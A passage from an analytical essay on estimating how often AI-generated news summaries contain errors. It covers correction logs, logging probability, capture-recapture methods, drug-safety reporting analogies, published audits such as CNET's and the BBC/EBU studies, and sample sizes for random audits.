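|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 100 | 10% | 10 | 91% |
| Misleading emphasis | 100 | 1% | 1 | 9% |

The two kinds are equally common in the summaries, but a reader of the log would conclude that the model's main problem is dates. In general, if there are $n_k$ errors of kind $k$ and each has logging probability $p_k$, the expected counts in the log make up these shares:

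$$\text{share}_k=\frac{n_kp_k}{\sum_j n_jp_j}$$

A corrections log alone can't show how many errors of each kind a newsroom made. If a newsroom makes 100 date errors, each with a 10 percent chance of being logged, and 100 errors of misleading emphasis, each with a 1 percent chance, its log will contain on average ten date errors and one case of misleading emphasis. A newsroom with 100 date errors and only ten cases of misleading emphasis, all with a 10 percent chance of being logged, would have the same averages. If errors are logged independently, there is also a 37 percent chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of the first newsroom's 100 cases of misleading emphasis appear in its log.

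Small differences at each stage can multiply into a tenfold gap in the probability that an error is logged. This happens if misleading emphasis is half as likely as a wrong date to be spotted, half as likely to be reported once spotted, and 40 percent as likely to get a correction once reported.

Anyone can check a date against a calendar, but a complaint about emphasis needs an argument. Brookings' *Corrections* (1998) cites the media scholar D. Charles Whitney, who observed that audiences care most about "subjective errors" but news organisations are more likely to correct objective ones. By convention, American newspapers handled disputes over analysis and emphasis through letters to the editor and opinion pieces.

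Brookings' main example is a 1996 profile of the presidential candidate Pat Buchanan on ABC's *Nightline*. Buchanan's sister attacked the programme as a smear on the Catholic Church. The anchor, Ted Koppel, defended the portrait as a whole and apologised only for the claim that Buchanan's father had regularly listened to a certain radio preacher. A log of *Nightline*'s corrections would include the claim about the preacher but not the sister's larger complaint, whether or not it was justified.

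The gap may be even wider for AI summaries, because a reader who dislikes the emphasis of three bullet points can read the article instead of writing a letter. This is another reason to give little weight to the wrong dates among the Bloomberg and Sacramento Bee errors.

### Why an outlet that corrects openly looks worse

Correction counts can also mislead when used to compare publishers. Suppose one newsroom makes 25 errors in its AI summaries and publishes corrections for 40 percent of them, or ten, while another makes 50 errors and publishes corrections for 2 percent, or one. The first newsroom made half as many errors, but a reader who judged by the correction logs would think it made ten times as many.

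Maier describes how National Public Radio adopted a vigorous policy of finding and correcting its mistakes. Its corrections page then listed nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years. NPR's journalists can't have suddenly started making more than 20 times as many errors, so almost all of the increase must have come from the policy.

The New York Times published an average of one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Jack Shafer, who wrote the Slate column about Maier's research, thought the newspaper deserved praise for this because it had started inviting complaints by email and on a toll-free phone line. Those invitations may explain the increase, but unlike NPR's, it took 22 years, and the newspaper could have changed in many other ways over that time.

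The European fact-checkers differ just as widely. Brautović and colleagues counted 231 corrections for 2,232 fact checks at the German organisation CORRECTIV, and four for 11,563 at Polígrafo in Portugal. CORRECTIV's rate is about 300 times as high, but it is very unlikely to make 300 times as many mistakes per article, especially since both organisations follow the same code. The exact ratio is uncertain because the researchers took CORRECTIV's total from a separate database, while its own website listed only 255 fact checks. Using the smaller number would widen the gap. The researchers also found that output explained only about 2 percent of the variation in correction rates between organisations. They suggest that transparency, workflow, resources and newsroom culture could account for the differences, but they didn't measure those.

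A newsroom that understands this has a reason to keep quiet about its mistakes. Some fact-checkers argue that more visible corrections would expose them to attacks on their reputation. Journalists inside a newspaper can have an even more direct incentive. In the 1990s, Washington Post ombudsman Geneva Overholser reported that the paper's journalists had learned not to raise a mistake with their editors if nobody had complained. More than a decade later, a subsequent ombudsman, Andy Alexander, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some of them years old, and wrote that staff could ignore such requests "with little consequence".

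Bloomberg's three dozen corrections made it the standard example of AI summaries going wrong. A publisher that deleted its faulty bullet points without a notice would have attracted much less attention. The corrections don't show whether Bloomberg's summaries were better or worse than other publishers', because a newsroom can have a long list of corrections because it is honest, because its AI tool is bad, or both. To tell which, someone would have to check summaries that nobody had complained about.

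## Turning a count of corrections into an error rate

To turn a count of corrections into an error rate, a researcher needs to know how many summaries the newsroom published and what share of the faulty ones led to a correction. Three dozen corrected summaries would be a very bad result out of 100, but might be a very good one out of 100,000. Bloomberg doesn't seem to have released either number, so an outsider can only work out which error rates are compatible with its corrections, and that range is very wide.

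### Summaries generated, published or read

An error rate can be a share of the summaries that an AI tool generated, of those that a newsroom published, or of those that people read. These rates can differ widely. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes an AI tool at the newspaper Bergens Tidende that writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter and then an editor check it. Jan Stian Vold, the newspaper's development editor, guesses that about one in ten needs a fix. At 15 to 20 stories a day, that would be about 550 to 730 fixes a year. But as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way, so a researcher would find almost nothing to count on its corrections page.

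The one-in-ten figure doesn't measure how often summaries are unfaithful, because most fixes deal with awkward wording or a missing key point, and Vold "almost never" sees invented facts. The figure is also only a guess, and Trattner runs a research centre that the newspaper helps fund.

Counting what a tool generates gets harder when software does some of the checking. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one AI model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for new articles, and another model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026 the checking model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A publisher could include the rejected attempts in its total or leave them out, and an outsider wouldn't know which.

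When errors are counted from corrections, the denominator has to be the number of published summaries, since a newsroom doesn't correct what it never published. The number of generated summaries is the right denominator for comparing AI models, because using only published ones would credit a model with its editors' work.

An estimate of how often readers are misinformed should weight each summary by its audience. Suppose a newsroom publishes 1,000 summaries, of which ten are wrong. One of the wrong summaries appears above a breaking story and is read by 100,000 people, while every other summary is read by 1,000. Then 1 percent of the summaries are wrong, but about 10 percent of readings are of a wrong summary. Newsrooms rarely publish readership for individual articles, so outsiders will usually have to settle for the share of published summaries that are wrong.

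### The rate formula

Let $C$ be the number of corrected summaries, $N$ the number published, and $p$ the logging probability, which here means the chance that a faulty summary ends up as a public correction that a researcher can find. The estimated number of faulty summaries $E$ and the error rate $r$ are then

$$E=\frac{C}{p},\qquad r=\frac{C}{pN}$$

If the Eastmere paper publishes 2,000 AI summaries in a year and corrects four, and each faulty summary has a 10 percent chance of getting a logged correction, then about 40 summaries were faulty, or 2 percent. If that chance is 1 percent, about 400 were faulty, or 20 percent.

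A summary with two errors should count once, because $N$ counts summaries too. $p$ also has to be the average logging probability over all the faulty summaries, including those with errors that hardly anyone corrects. Suppose the 100 wrong dates and 100 cases of misleading emphasis in the earlier example were each in a different summary. The newsroom would log 11 of the 200 summaries on average. The average logging probability is 5.5 percent, halfway between 10 percent for dates and 1 percent for emphasis, and dividing 11 by 0.055 gives the correct total of 200. A researcher who measured the logging probability only for wrong dates would divide by 0.10 and get 110.

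### Bounds for Bloomberg

The period from January 15, 2025, when Bloomberg launched its summaries, to March 29, when The Washington Times published its count, is 73 days. An estimate for those days needs five assumptions:

1. Bloomberg corrected 36 summaries. The New York Times reported "at least three dozen", so the real number may be higher.
2. Bloomberg published 1,000 summaries a day on average, weekends included. This is a guess.
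3. Throughout the period, 1 percent of summaries failed the company's standards. Bloomberg said only that 99 percent "currently" met them.
4. Bloomberg published every failing summary.
5. All 36 corrected summaries were among the failures.

Bloomberg would then have published 73,000 summaries and corrected about 0.05 percent of them. About 730 would have failed its standards, and the 36 corrections would cover about 5 percent of those. The table repeats the calculation for other volumes.

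| Summaries a day | Total in 73 days | Share corrected | Failures, at 1 percent | Share of failures corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14,600 | 0.25% | 146 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 73,000 | 0.05% | 730 | 5% |
| 2,000 | 146,000 | 0.025% | 1,460 | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 365,000 | 0.01% | 3,650 | 1% |

The last row is a rough ceiling. Bloomberg says its news service produces over 5,000 stories a day, according to InPublishing's *Investors harness Bloomberg’s expanded AI tools to discover and summarize news*. The number of summaries in early 2025 was probably well below that, because at launch they appeared only on new stories by Bloomberg journalists, as WatersTechnology reported. Bloomberg later extended them to other news sources on its terminal, so a later count of corrections would need a larger denominator.

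The "share corrected" column gives a minimum error rate. It depends only on the volume and on the corrected summaries having been wrong, not on the 99 percent statement. Even at 5,000 summaries a day, at least one in 10,000 contained an error.

The number of corrections doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate. If Bloomberg corrected only about 0.9 percent of its faulty summaries, close to the share of errors corrected by the ten newspapers Maier studied, then about 4,000 summaries were faulty. That would be 27 percent of all summaries if Bloomberg published 200 a day, 5.5 percent at 1,000 a day and 1.1 percent at 5,000. Nobody has measured the share Bloomberg corrected, but it was probably higher than Maier's figure, because readers can compare a bullet point with the article directly below it and journalists were watching the new feature closely.

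### What the 99 percent might mean

Bloomberg didn't define the "editorial standards" in the statement that Siegler quotes, so some unfaithful summaries may have met them. If so, the corrections cover a smaller share of the errors than the table suggests.

Bloomberg also did not say whether the failing summaries reached readers. At 1,000 summaries a day, if journalists had stopped 600 of the 730 failures before publication, 130 would have been published. The 36 corrections would then equal 28 percent of the published failures, instead of 5 percent of all 730.

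Rounding matters too. "99 percent" could be anything from 98.5 to 99.5, which at 1,000 a day means between 365 and 1,095 failures.

The Washington Times cited the 99 percent figure as evidence that removals were "by far the exception", apparently treating the remaining 1 percent as the summaries Bloomberg had taken down. If that is right and Bloomberg took down about 36, it published only about 3,600 summaries in the whole period, or about 50 a day. That seems low for a company that publishes thousands of articles daily, unless most of them had no summary. The other possibility is that Bloomberg took down hundreds of summaries and the two newspapers found only a few dozen. Knowing how Bloomberg calculated the figure would help more than further estimates.

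### How much a count of 36 can vary by chance

Another ten weeks would probably not produce exactly 36 corrections, even if the AI tool and the newsroom stayed the same. If corrections happen independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A mean of 36 gives a standard deviation of 6. With 36 corrections observed, the 95 percent interval for the underlying ten-week average runs from about 25 to 50.

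The statistical uncertainty in the count is small compared with the uncertainty about how many faulty summaries are logged as corrections. If 5 percent are logged, 25 to 50 corrections imply 500 to 1,000 faulty summaries, a twofold range. If the count is fixed at 36 and anywhere from 1 to 25 percent are logged, the number of faulty summaries could be anywhere from 144 to 3,600, a 25-fold range. An error rate published with only the statistical interval would look far more precise than it is.

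The interval may also be too narrow because errors in AI summaries can come in clusters, for example when a newsroom changes its prompt or when reporters update one complicated tariff story all day. And it doesn't allow for corrections that the journalists failed to find.

A count of zero also leaves the error rate uncertain. If the true average were three corrections, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none, so three is the usual upper limit on the average. If each faulty summary has a 5 percent chance of leading to a logged correction, three corrections correspond to 60 faulty summaries, so a newsroom with no corrections may still have published several dozen.

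### Estimating the corrections that both searches missed

Two lists of corrections can give an estimate of how many corrections are on neither list. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch already has a mark.

Suppose one search for Bloomberg's corrections finds 36, another finds 20, and 12 corrections are on both lists. The 12 is invented, because neither newspaper published its full list. The first search found 12 of the 20 corrections on the second list, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the corrections, there were 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60 in total.

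That simple calculation is slightly biased when the numbers are small. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version, which adjusts for this:

$$\hat T=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=\frac{37\times 21}{13}-1\approx 59$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of cases on both. The lists contain 36 + 20 − 12 = 44 different cases, so the estimate implies about 15 more that neither search found. The result depends heavily on the overlap. If only four cases were on both lists, the estimate would be about 154, and if all 20 cases on the shorter list were also on the longer one, it would be 36.

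The 59 is an estimate of Bloomberg's published corrections, not its errors. An error that nobody noticed, or that an editor fixed without a notice, can't appear on either list. At 1,000 summaries a day, replacing 36 with 59 raises the lower bound on the error rate from 0.05 to 0.08 percent. The estimate adjusts for what a search misses at the last of the five steps in the logging probability, but not for losses at the other four.

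The method also assumes that finding a case in one search doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that when cases on one list are more likely to be on the other, the estimate comes out too low. In its example, the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis in one database are often also responsible for reporting the case to the others. The two Bloomberg searches have a similar problem, because The Washington Times cited the New York Times report and may have started from it.

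Two web searches would be a poor pair even if neither reporter knew about the other's work, because search engines tend to return the same prominent stories. Suppose Bloomberg had published 100 corrections, 40 on prominent stories and 60 on obscure ones. One search finds 32 of the prominent ones and four of the obscure ones, and the other finds 16 and four. The lists again have 36 and 20 cases, and by chance they would share about 13, nearly all prominent. The formula would then give a total of roughly 55 instead of 100.

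Different definitions can instead make the estimate too high. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* applied capture-recapture to hospital records and drug-safety reports. Its researchers checked several conditions, including that both sources define a case in exactly the same way and cover the same period. The Washington Times counted removed summaries, while the New York Times counted corrected ones. If some removals didn't qualify as corrections, they could never appear in both counts, and the smaller overlap would inflate the estimated total. With errors in both directions, even the real overlap wouldn't produce a trustworthy number for Bloomberg.

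The French review recommends using at least three sources, which makes it possible to test whether they depend on one another. Where a newsroom allows it, replacing one of the sources with a random sample is better. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) notes that the usual independence assumption is hard to meet, but that it holds if one source is a simple random sample drawn without regard to the other. The other source then doesn't need to be representative. For AI summaries, this means an audit that checks randomly chosen summaries against their articles. The audit can also find errors that never led to a correction, so the resulting total is of errors rather than corrections.

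### More errors, more summaries or more scrutiny

Rearranging the formula gives $C=Nrp$. If a newsroom's corrections triple, it may have published three times as many summaries, made errors three times as often, or become three times as likely to log them. Dividing by $N$ accounts for the number of summaries, but separating the error rate $r$ from the logging probability $p$ is harder.

Error reports to Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, are an unusually clear recent example of reports rising only because scrutiny did. For more than 50 years he has invited readers to report mistakes in his books. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) says that readers with language models now send reports faster than he can read them. The copies people already owned had no new mistakes. Knuth sampled the recent reports and found that the vast majority repeated earlier ones, so counting reports would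 be even more misleading than counting distinct errors. He has stopped looking at reports submitted after November 25, 2026, until he can post updated lists of the known errors. A count of only the reports he processes would surge and then stop, even though the books hadn't changed.

Corrections to AI summaries might rise even as the summaries improve, because readers can use a chatbot to compare a summary with its article.

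Drug regulators lack the same two numbers. Doctors, patients and companies send them reports of suspected side effects, but many cases go unreported. The US regulator, the FDA, warns users of its database that they can't use the reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. A disclaimer quoted by the law firm Reed Smith gives two reasons, "potential under-reporting" ($p$ in the formula) and "lack of information about frequency of use" ($N$).

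In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) analysed 407,882 reports from 2012 to 2021 and divided each year's total by the number of patients with at least one outpatient prescription. Reports per 10,000 patients rose from 4.1 in 2012 to 10.1 in 2021, so a growing number of patients couldn't account for the increase. The rise from 5.6 in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018 was larger than the net increase over the whole period, because the rate had fallen again by 2021.

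Dubrall and colleagues then split the reports by seriousness and by who sent them. The rate for serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 until 2020 and fell slightly in 2021. The rate for non-serious reactions reported by consumers rose more than 30-fold. An EU rule requiring drug companies to forward all non-serious reports took full effect in November 2017, just before the jump. They conclude that the rule was the most likely cause, and stress that reporting rates do not measure how often side effects actually occur.

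A newsroom dataset can also count serious errors separately. Suppose a newspaper adds a button for reporting errors, and its corrections rise from 10 to 30 per 10,000 summaries. If five of the corrections are for serious errors both before and after, the button is the likely explanation. If serious errors have tripled too, the AI tool may have got worse. This comparison isn't proof, since a new model could make more small mistakes but no more serious ones, but it is much better than looking only at the total. The dataset should also record when correction policies, labels and complaint forms change.

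Dubrall and colleagues assigned each report to the year it arrived, so some reactions were counted in the year after they happened. For AI summaries, it is safer to count each correction under the date its summary appeared, and to allow a few weeks for late corrections before comparing periods.

Other parts of drug safety don't apply to newsroom corrections. Dubrall and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that people report only 5 to 10 percent of side effects, but they consider most older studies of under-reporting out of date even for drugs. The estimate's similarity to the 5 percent in the Bloomberg table is a coincidence. A drug report is also only a suspicion, because the patient's illness may have caused the symptom. Corrections are better data in that respect, because anyone with a summary and its article can check whether they conflict. But they are worse data in that newsrooms, unlike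 drug companies, generally have no legal duty to pass on reports about their own products.

The timing of the Bloomberg counts is also a problem. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes the "Weber effect", in which reports about a drug increase right after launch and later decline. Both newspapers counted Bloomberg's corrections in the first ten weeks, when the summaries were newest and most interesting to reporters. If a new count were lower, Bloomberg's summaries might have improved, or people might have stopped looking for errors.

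The most believable comparison is within one newsroom, over a short period, around a known change. Suppose a newsroom switches to a new model on May 1, and it corrects 12 of its 10,000 summaries from April and four of its 10,000 from May. Readers' willingness to complain and the newsroom's policies probably changed little in that time. Even so, if the models were equally good, 16 corrections would split at least that unevenly about 8 percent of the time. The newsroom would need several more months of data to be confident that the new model was better.

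Comparing publishers is much harder, because a difference in corrections per summary shows which one makes more errors only if it is larger than any plausible difference in logging. Logging can differ widely even for grave events. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 percent of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national monitoring programme, and a study at one Australian centre where 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report, a rate about 18 times as high. Suppose one publisher issues five times as many corrections per summary as another, and their logging probabilities could differ by a factor of 18 in either direction. The first publisher's error rate could then be anything from less than a third of the other's to 90 times as high.

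## Auditing a random sample alongside the log

An audit also finds errors that nobody reported, so it can measure the logging probability directly. If auditors find 100 wrong dates and the correction log contains 10 of them, the logging probability for wrong dates is 10 percent.

### CNET's review of 77 articles

The CNET case shows how much an audit can add to the public record. In January 2023, another site, Futurism, reported errors in one of the 77 explainers that CNET had published with AI help since November 2022. CNET's editors then reviewed all 77, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, didn't announce how many needed correcting, but The Verge reported that 41 did, according to Roush (2023) in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*.

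Outsiders had apparently challenged one of those 41 articles, or 2.4 percent. The other 40 had been online for up to two months and might never have been corrected if CNET had fixed only the article in the news.

That 2.4 percent counts serious and trivial errors together. One explainer said a saver who deposited $10,000 at 3 percent interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when the correct figure is $300. Guglielmo classed only "a small number" of articles as substantial cases. Other corrections dealt with incomplete company names, transposed numbers or vague language, and at least one replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". If five articles had substantial errors and the challenged one was among them, outsiders had caught 20 percent of the serious cases.

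The 77 articles CNET wrote with AI were explainers rather than summaries, and made up about 1 percent of what it published in that period. CNET doesn't seem to have reviewed a matching set written without AI. Editors who checked 77 ordinary explainers as carefully would have found some vague language too.

### The BBC and EBU tests of AI assistants

The best-known audits by journalists tested chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The BBC published the first in February 2025. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions, according to Digital Content Next. They gave the assistants access to the BBC's website and asked them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject then rated the answers.

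BBC research found significant issues in 51 percent of AI assistants' answers and at least some issues in 91 percent, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13 percent differed from the article or weren't in it.

The BBC also reported a factual error rate of 19 percent. Owen (2025) gives this as a share of all answers, but Research Live gives it as a share of the answers that cited BBC content. The narrower version is probably right, because the BBC later reported that 31 percent of all answers had significant accuracy problems.

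The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a much larger test, which they reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 organisations in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants, and some added questions of their own. In all, 271 journalists rated just over 3,000 answers. The main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, and the journalists found a significant issue in 45 percent of those.

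| What the journalists rated | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Whether the cited source supports the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Whether there is enough context | 14% |
| Accuracy of quotations, in the 1,053 answers that had any | 12% |

The first row comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but it also includes answers with no source at all. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, often because it provided no link, compared with 18 percent for the other three assistants together. The accuracy row mostly measures factuality, since journalists judged each answer against the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

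Neither figure is an error rate for article summaries. EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is easy to misread that way because it applies the word "misrepresent" to the whole 45 percent. An assistant that answers a question has to find its own sources, and some of the worst errors happened at that stage. In late May 2025, three of the four assistants told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still the pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that included the date of his death. A tool that summarizes one new article about Pope Leo XIV has much less opportunity to make that mistake.

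A newer test supports this distinction. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in February 2026. Four of the chatbots scored over 90 percent, though scores fell when the chatbots had to answer without a list of options. More than 70 percent of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always answered correctly. The team scored the answers automatically, so this wasn't a repeat of the journalists' audit.

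No full repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still using the figures from October 2025, and the assistants have changed several times since then.

The assistants may already have been improving in 2025. Among answers that the BBC's own journalists rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 percent of 362 answers to 37 percent of 237. That drop is about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, but that drop is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The two rounds also used different questions, and the second had fewer about developing stories, which are difficult for assistants. However, the first round used paid versions of at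 least three of the assistants, and the second used free ones.

### Tests that supplied the text

Two other audits come closer to newsroom summaries because the AI tools were given the text to summarize. CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025) describes a test led by Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University. Her team gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. They used three prompts for short summaries of about 200 words and three for long ones of about 500. They ran each prompt five times, because a tool can give a different summary each time, and compared the results with human-written summaries.

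Every tool except Gemini wrote better short summaries than the humans did, and the tools' short summaries contained almost no invented facts. ChatGPT got fewer than 1 percent of its facts wrong. The long summaries had more inventions and only about half the facts in the human versions. The missing facts count as omissions only if the human writers chose the right facts to include. Still, they are a reason to be careful with McClatchy's longer rewrites. All four models are now well out of date.

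*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of article summaries. The researchers opened 13,777 political articles from 15 US news outlets in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet, and asked each browser's assistant for a summary. An AI model then compared each sentence of the 41,331 summaries with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. The model couldn't confirm or rule out the other 14.7 percent. People checked the model's classifications of 880 sentences from 90 summaries and agreed with 94 percent.

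Most of the faults were small. A contradiction could be as minor as a plural in place of a singular, and one "contradicted" sentence was right because the summary had corrected a mistake in the article. But nine of the 90 summaries that people checked contained a claim with no basis in the article.

Attribution errors were the most common type in that sample. If two people said different things, a summary might attribute both statements to both people. The Sacramento Bee made a similar error when it combined different women's experiences in one sentence. Wrong dates and times make up half of the six newsroom errors that press reports describe, so the public record may well overstate how common they are. The comparison is only suggestive, because no newsroom edited the browsers' summaries and Xia and colleagues classified errors differently.

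The results also depend on whether auditors count sentences or summaries. Edge was the most accurate browser by sentence, with 88.3 percent of its sentences supported, against 83.4 percent for Comet. But 42.1 percent of Comet's summaries had no unsupported sentences, compared with 25.3 percent of Edge's. Corrections apply to whole summaries, so an audit meant for comparison with a log should count summaries too. The two error rates differ widely even for short summaries. If 2.5 percent of sentences contradict the article and these contradictions occur independently, about 7 percent of three-sentence summaries contain at least one.

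### Newsrooms' checks of their own summaries

No newsroom seems to have published a random audit of its own AI article summaries. Bloomberg has released only its 99 percent figure. Newsrooms usually describe reviewing summaries before publication. NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, states under each summary box that journalists have reviewed the content, according to Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*. This review should reduce errors, but it can't show how many the reviewers missed.

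Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reports leaked results from the Washington Post's internal tests of Your Personal Podcast, an AI product that turns the paper's journalism into audio scripts. In three rounds, testers judged between 68 and 84 percent of the scripts unpublishable. The Post's product team recommended launching the podcasts anyway, as a work in progress, and the paper launched them in December 2025.

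Comparing this figure with Bloomberg's 99 percent would unfairly make the Post's tool look dozens of times worse. The Post told its testers to fail any script they had doubts about, and a podcast script can go wrong in more ways than three bullet points can. Staff complained about pronunciation as well as invented quotations, and a pass/fail score doesn't separate the two. The Post's figure, like Bloomberg's, therefore can't be converted into a rate of factual errors.

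### Drawing and checking the sample

An outsider can audit most newsroom summaries without permission, because the source article is on the same page. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single chatbot answer could take several hours, because they had to track down every claim. A bullet-point summary might take five minutes. At that speed, two people could each check 1,520 summaries in about 250 hours combined.

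The auditors should sample the summaries as they appear, for example by having a program pick one in ten at random throughout the year. A sample drawn from the website later will miss any summaries the publisher has removed, which are likely to include some of the worst.

As in the search for silent fixes, the program should save the article and the summary together. Xia and colleagues had browsers summarize live pages in February and March 2026, but the articles dated from January 2024 to June 2025, and the team took the article text for nine of the 15 outlets from an archive. Some apparent errors may therefore only reflect later updates. Some of the unverifiable sentences also came from other material on the web page, so the saved copy should include everything the tool could read.

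Two people should then rate every summary independently, without knowing which ones the publisher has corrected. Having a second rater matters more when errors are rare. If 15 of 1,520 summaries are faulty and a rater wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones, that rater will raise about 30 false alarms, twice the number of real errors. Rechecking the flagged summaries would remove most of the false alarms, and the EBU study rechecked every "significant" rating. But rechecking only flagged summaries can only lower the error count, because nobody looks again at the faulty ones that the first rater passed. Even careful raters disagree fairly often. Xia and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 87 percent of the sentences they both rated, with a kappa of 0.67.

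The EBU study's definitions of severity would work well. An inaccuracy is minor if it "would not materially mislead the reader" and significant if it could. Recording severity lets anyone calculate the logging probability for significant errors alone, which is fairer to a newsroom whose policy is not to publish notices about trivial ones.

It also helps to put some human-written summaries in the pile. CJR's test did this and found that the human ones were often worse.

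### How many summaries to check

The sample size depends on the expected error rate $r$ and the acceptable margin $d$ on either side of it. For 95 percent confidence,

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{d^2}=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.01\times 0.99}{0.005^2}\approx 1{,}520$$

So it takes about 1,520 summaries to estimate a 1 percent error rate to within half a percentage point. The table gives other cases, rounded to the nearest ten.

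| Expected error rate | Margin | Summaries to check | Faulty ones expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±0.5 points | 1,520 | 15 |
| 1% | ±0.25 points | 6,090 | 61 |
| 5% | ±1 point | 1,820 | 91 |
| 10% | ±2 points | 860 | 86 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of summaries to check. The number a newsroom publishes hardly matters unless it is small. If the Eastmere paper publishes only 2,000 summaries a year, checking about 865 is enough for the first row, because the sample is then a large part of the total.

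The formula is a little rough when the expected number of faulty summaries is as low as 15. If the auditors find 15 faulty summaries in 1,520, a more exact method gives an interval of about 0.55 to 1.6 percent. The expected rate is a guess, so it makes sense to check 200 or 300 summaries first. If 300 contain no errors, the rate is probably below 1 percent.

Comparing two publishers takes a larger sample. If one has an error rate of 1 percent and the other 2 percent, the auditors would need about 2,300 summaries from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is a lot of reading, but it could show whether the publishers' error rates differ, which correction counts can't.

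### Matching the audit with the log

A sample of this size is almost always too small to measure the logging probability by looking up each of its faulty summaries in the log. If the auditors find 15 faulty summaries and each had a 5 percent chance of a logged correction, there is a 46 percent chance that none of the 15 will be in the log.

A better method compares totals. The auditors use the sample to estimate how many errors of each kind the newsroom published, and then divide the number in the whole log by that estimate:

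$$\hat p_k=\frac{C_k}{a_k\times N/n}$$

Here $C_k$ is the number of summaries in the log with an error of kind $k$, and $a_k$ is the number with that kind of error that the auditors found in a random sample of $n$ of the $N$ published summaries. Both counts must cover the same period and use the same definitions.

Suppose a newsroom publishes 15,200 summaries in a year, none with more than one error, and auditors check a random sample of 1,520. Each error they find represents about ten in the full set. The numbers below are also invented.

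| Kind of error | Found in the sample | Estimated total | In the log | Logging probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time, place or amount | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Wrong person or thing | 5 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Not in the article | 20 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Altered quotation | 0 | Unknown | 3 | Unknown |

Wrong times, places and amounts outnumber unsupported additions by ten to one in the log, but the random sample of summaries contained 20 additions and only ten wrong times, places or amounts. The totals estimated from the sample are imprecise, ranging from about 48 to 184 for wrong times, places and amounts and from about 122 to 309 for additions. Even if the true totals were 184 and 122, the newsroom would have been more than six times as likely to log a wrong time, place or amount as an addition.

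The audit's organizers can also use the log to test the raters. They can mix the 16 logged summaries, in their original wording, into the raters' sample without telling them, and leave these cases out of the error rate. If the raters catch only 12 of the 16, they are probably missing about a quarter of the other errors. The estimated total for wrong times, places and amounts would then rise from 100 to about 133, and the logging probability would fall from 10 to 7.5 percent. The raters may miss a larger share of the errors outside the log, because the logged ones were conspicuous enough for somebody to notice.

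The auditors should copy the log before they show the newsroom what they found. CNET's editors corrected the articles after their review, so anyone who compared the review with the log a week later would have concluded that CNET logged nearly all its errors.

### Rare errors

The last row of the table has no answer because the sample contained no altered quotations. The log contains three, so there were at least that many in the year. If there had been more than about 28, a random tenth of the summaries would very probably have included one. The logging probability could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 100 percent, a range too wide to show whether altered quotations are common or just easy to catch.

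A larger random sample would narrow this down, but slowly. Auditors would have to read about 10,000 summaries to find ten cases of an error that occurs once in 1,000.

Software can find every summary that contains quotation marks, and if the newsroom published 600 of them, the auditors can check them all instead of sampling. Suppose they find 12 altered quotations, three of which are in the log. The logging probability for altered quotations is then 25 percent, two and a half times the figure for wrong times, places and amounts. A random sample of one in ten summaries would have had about a 28 percent chance of missing all 12.

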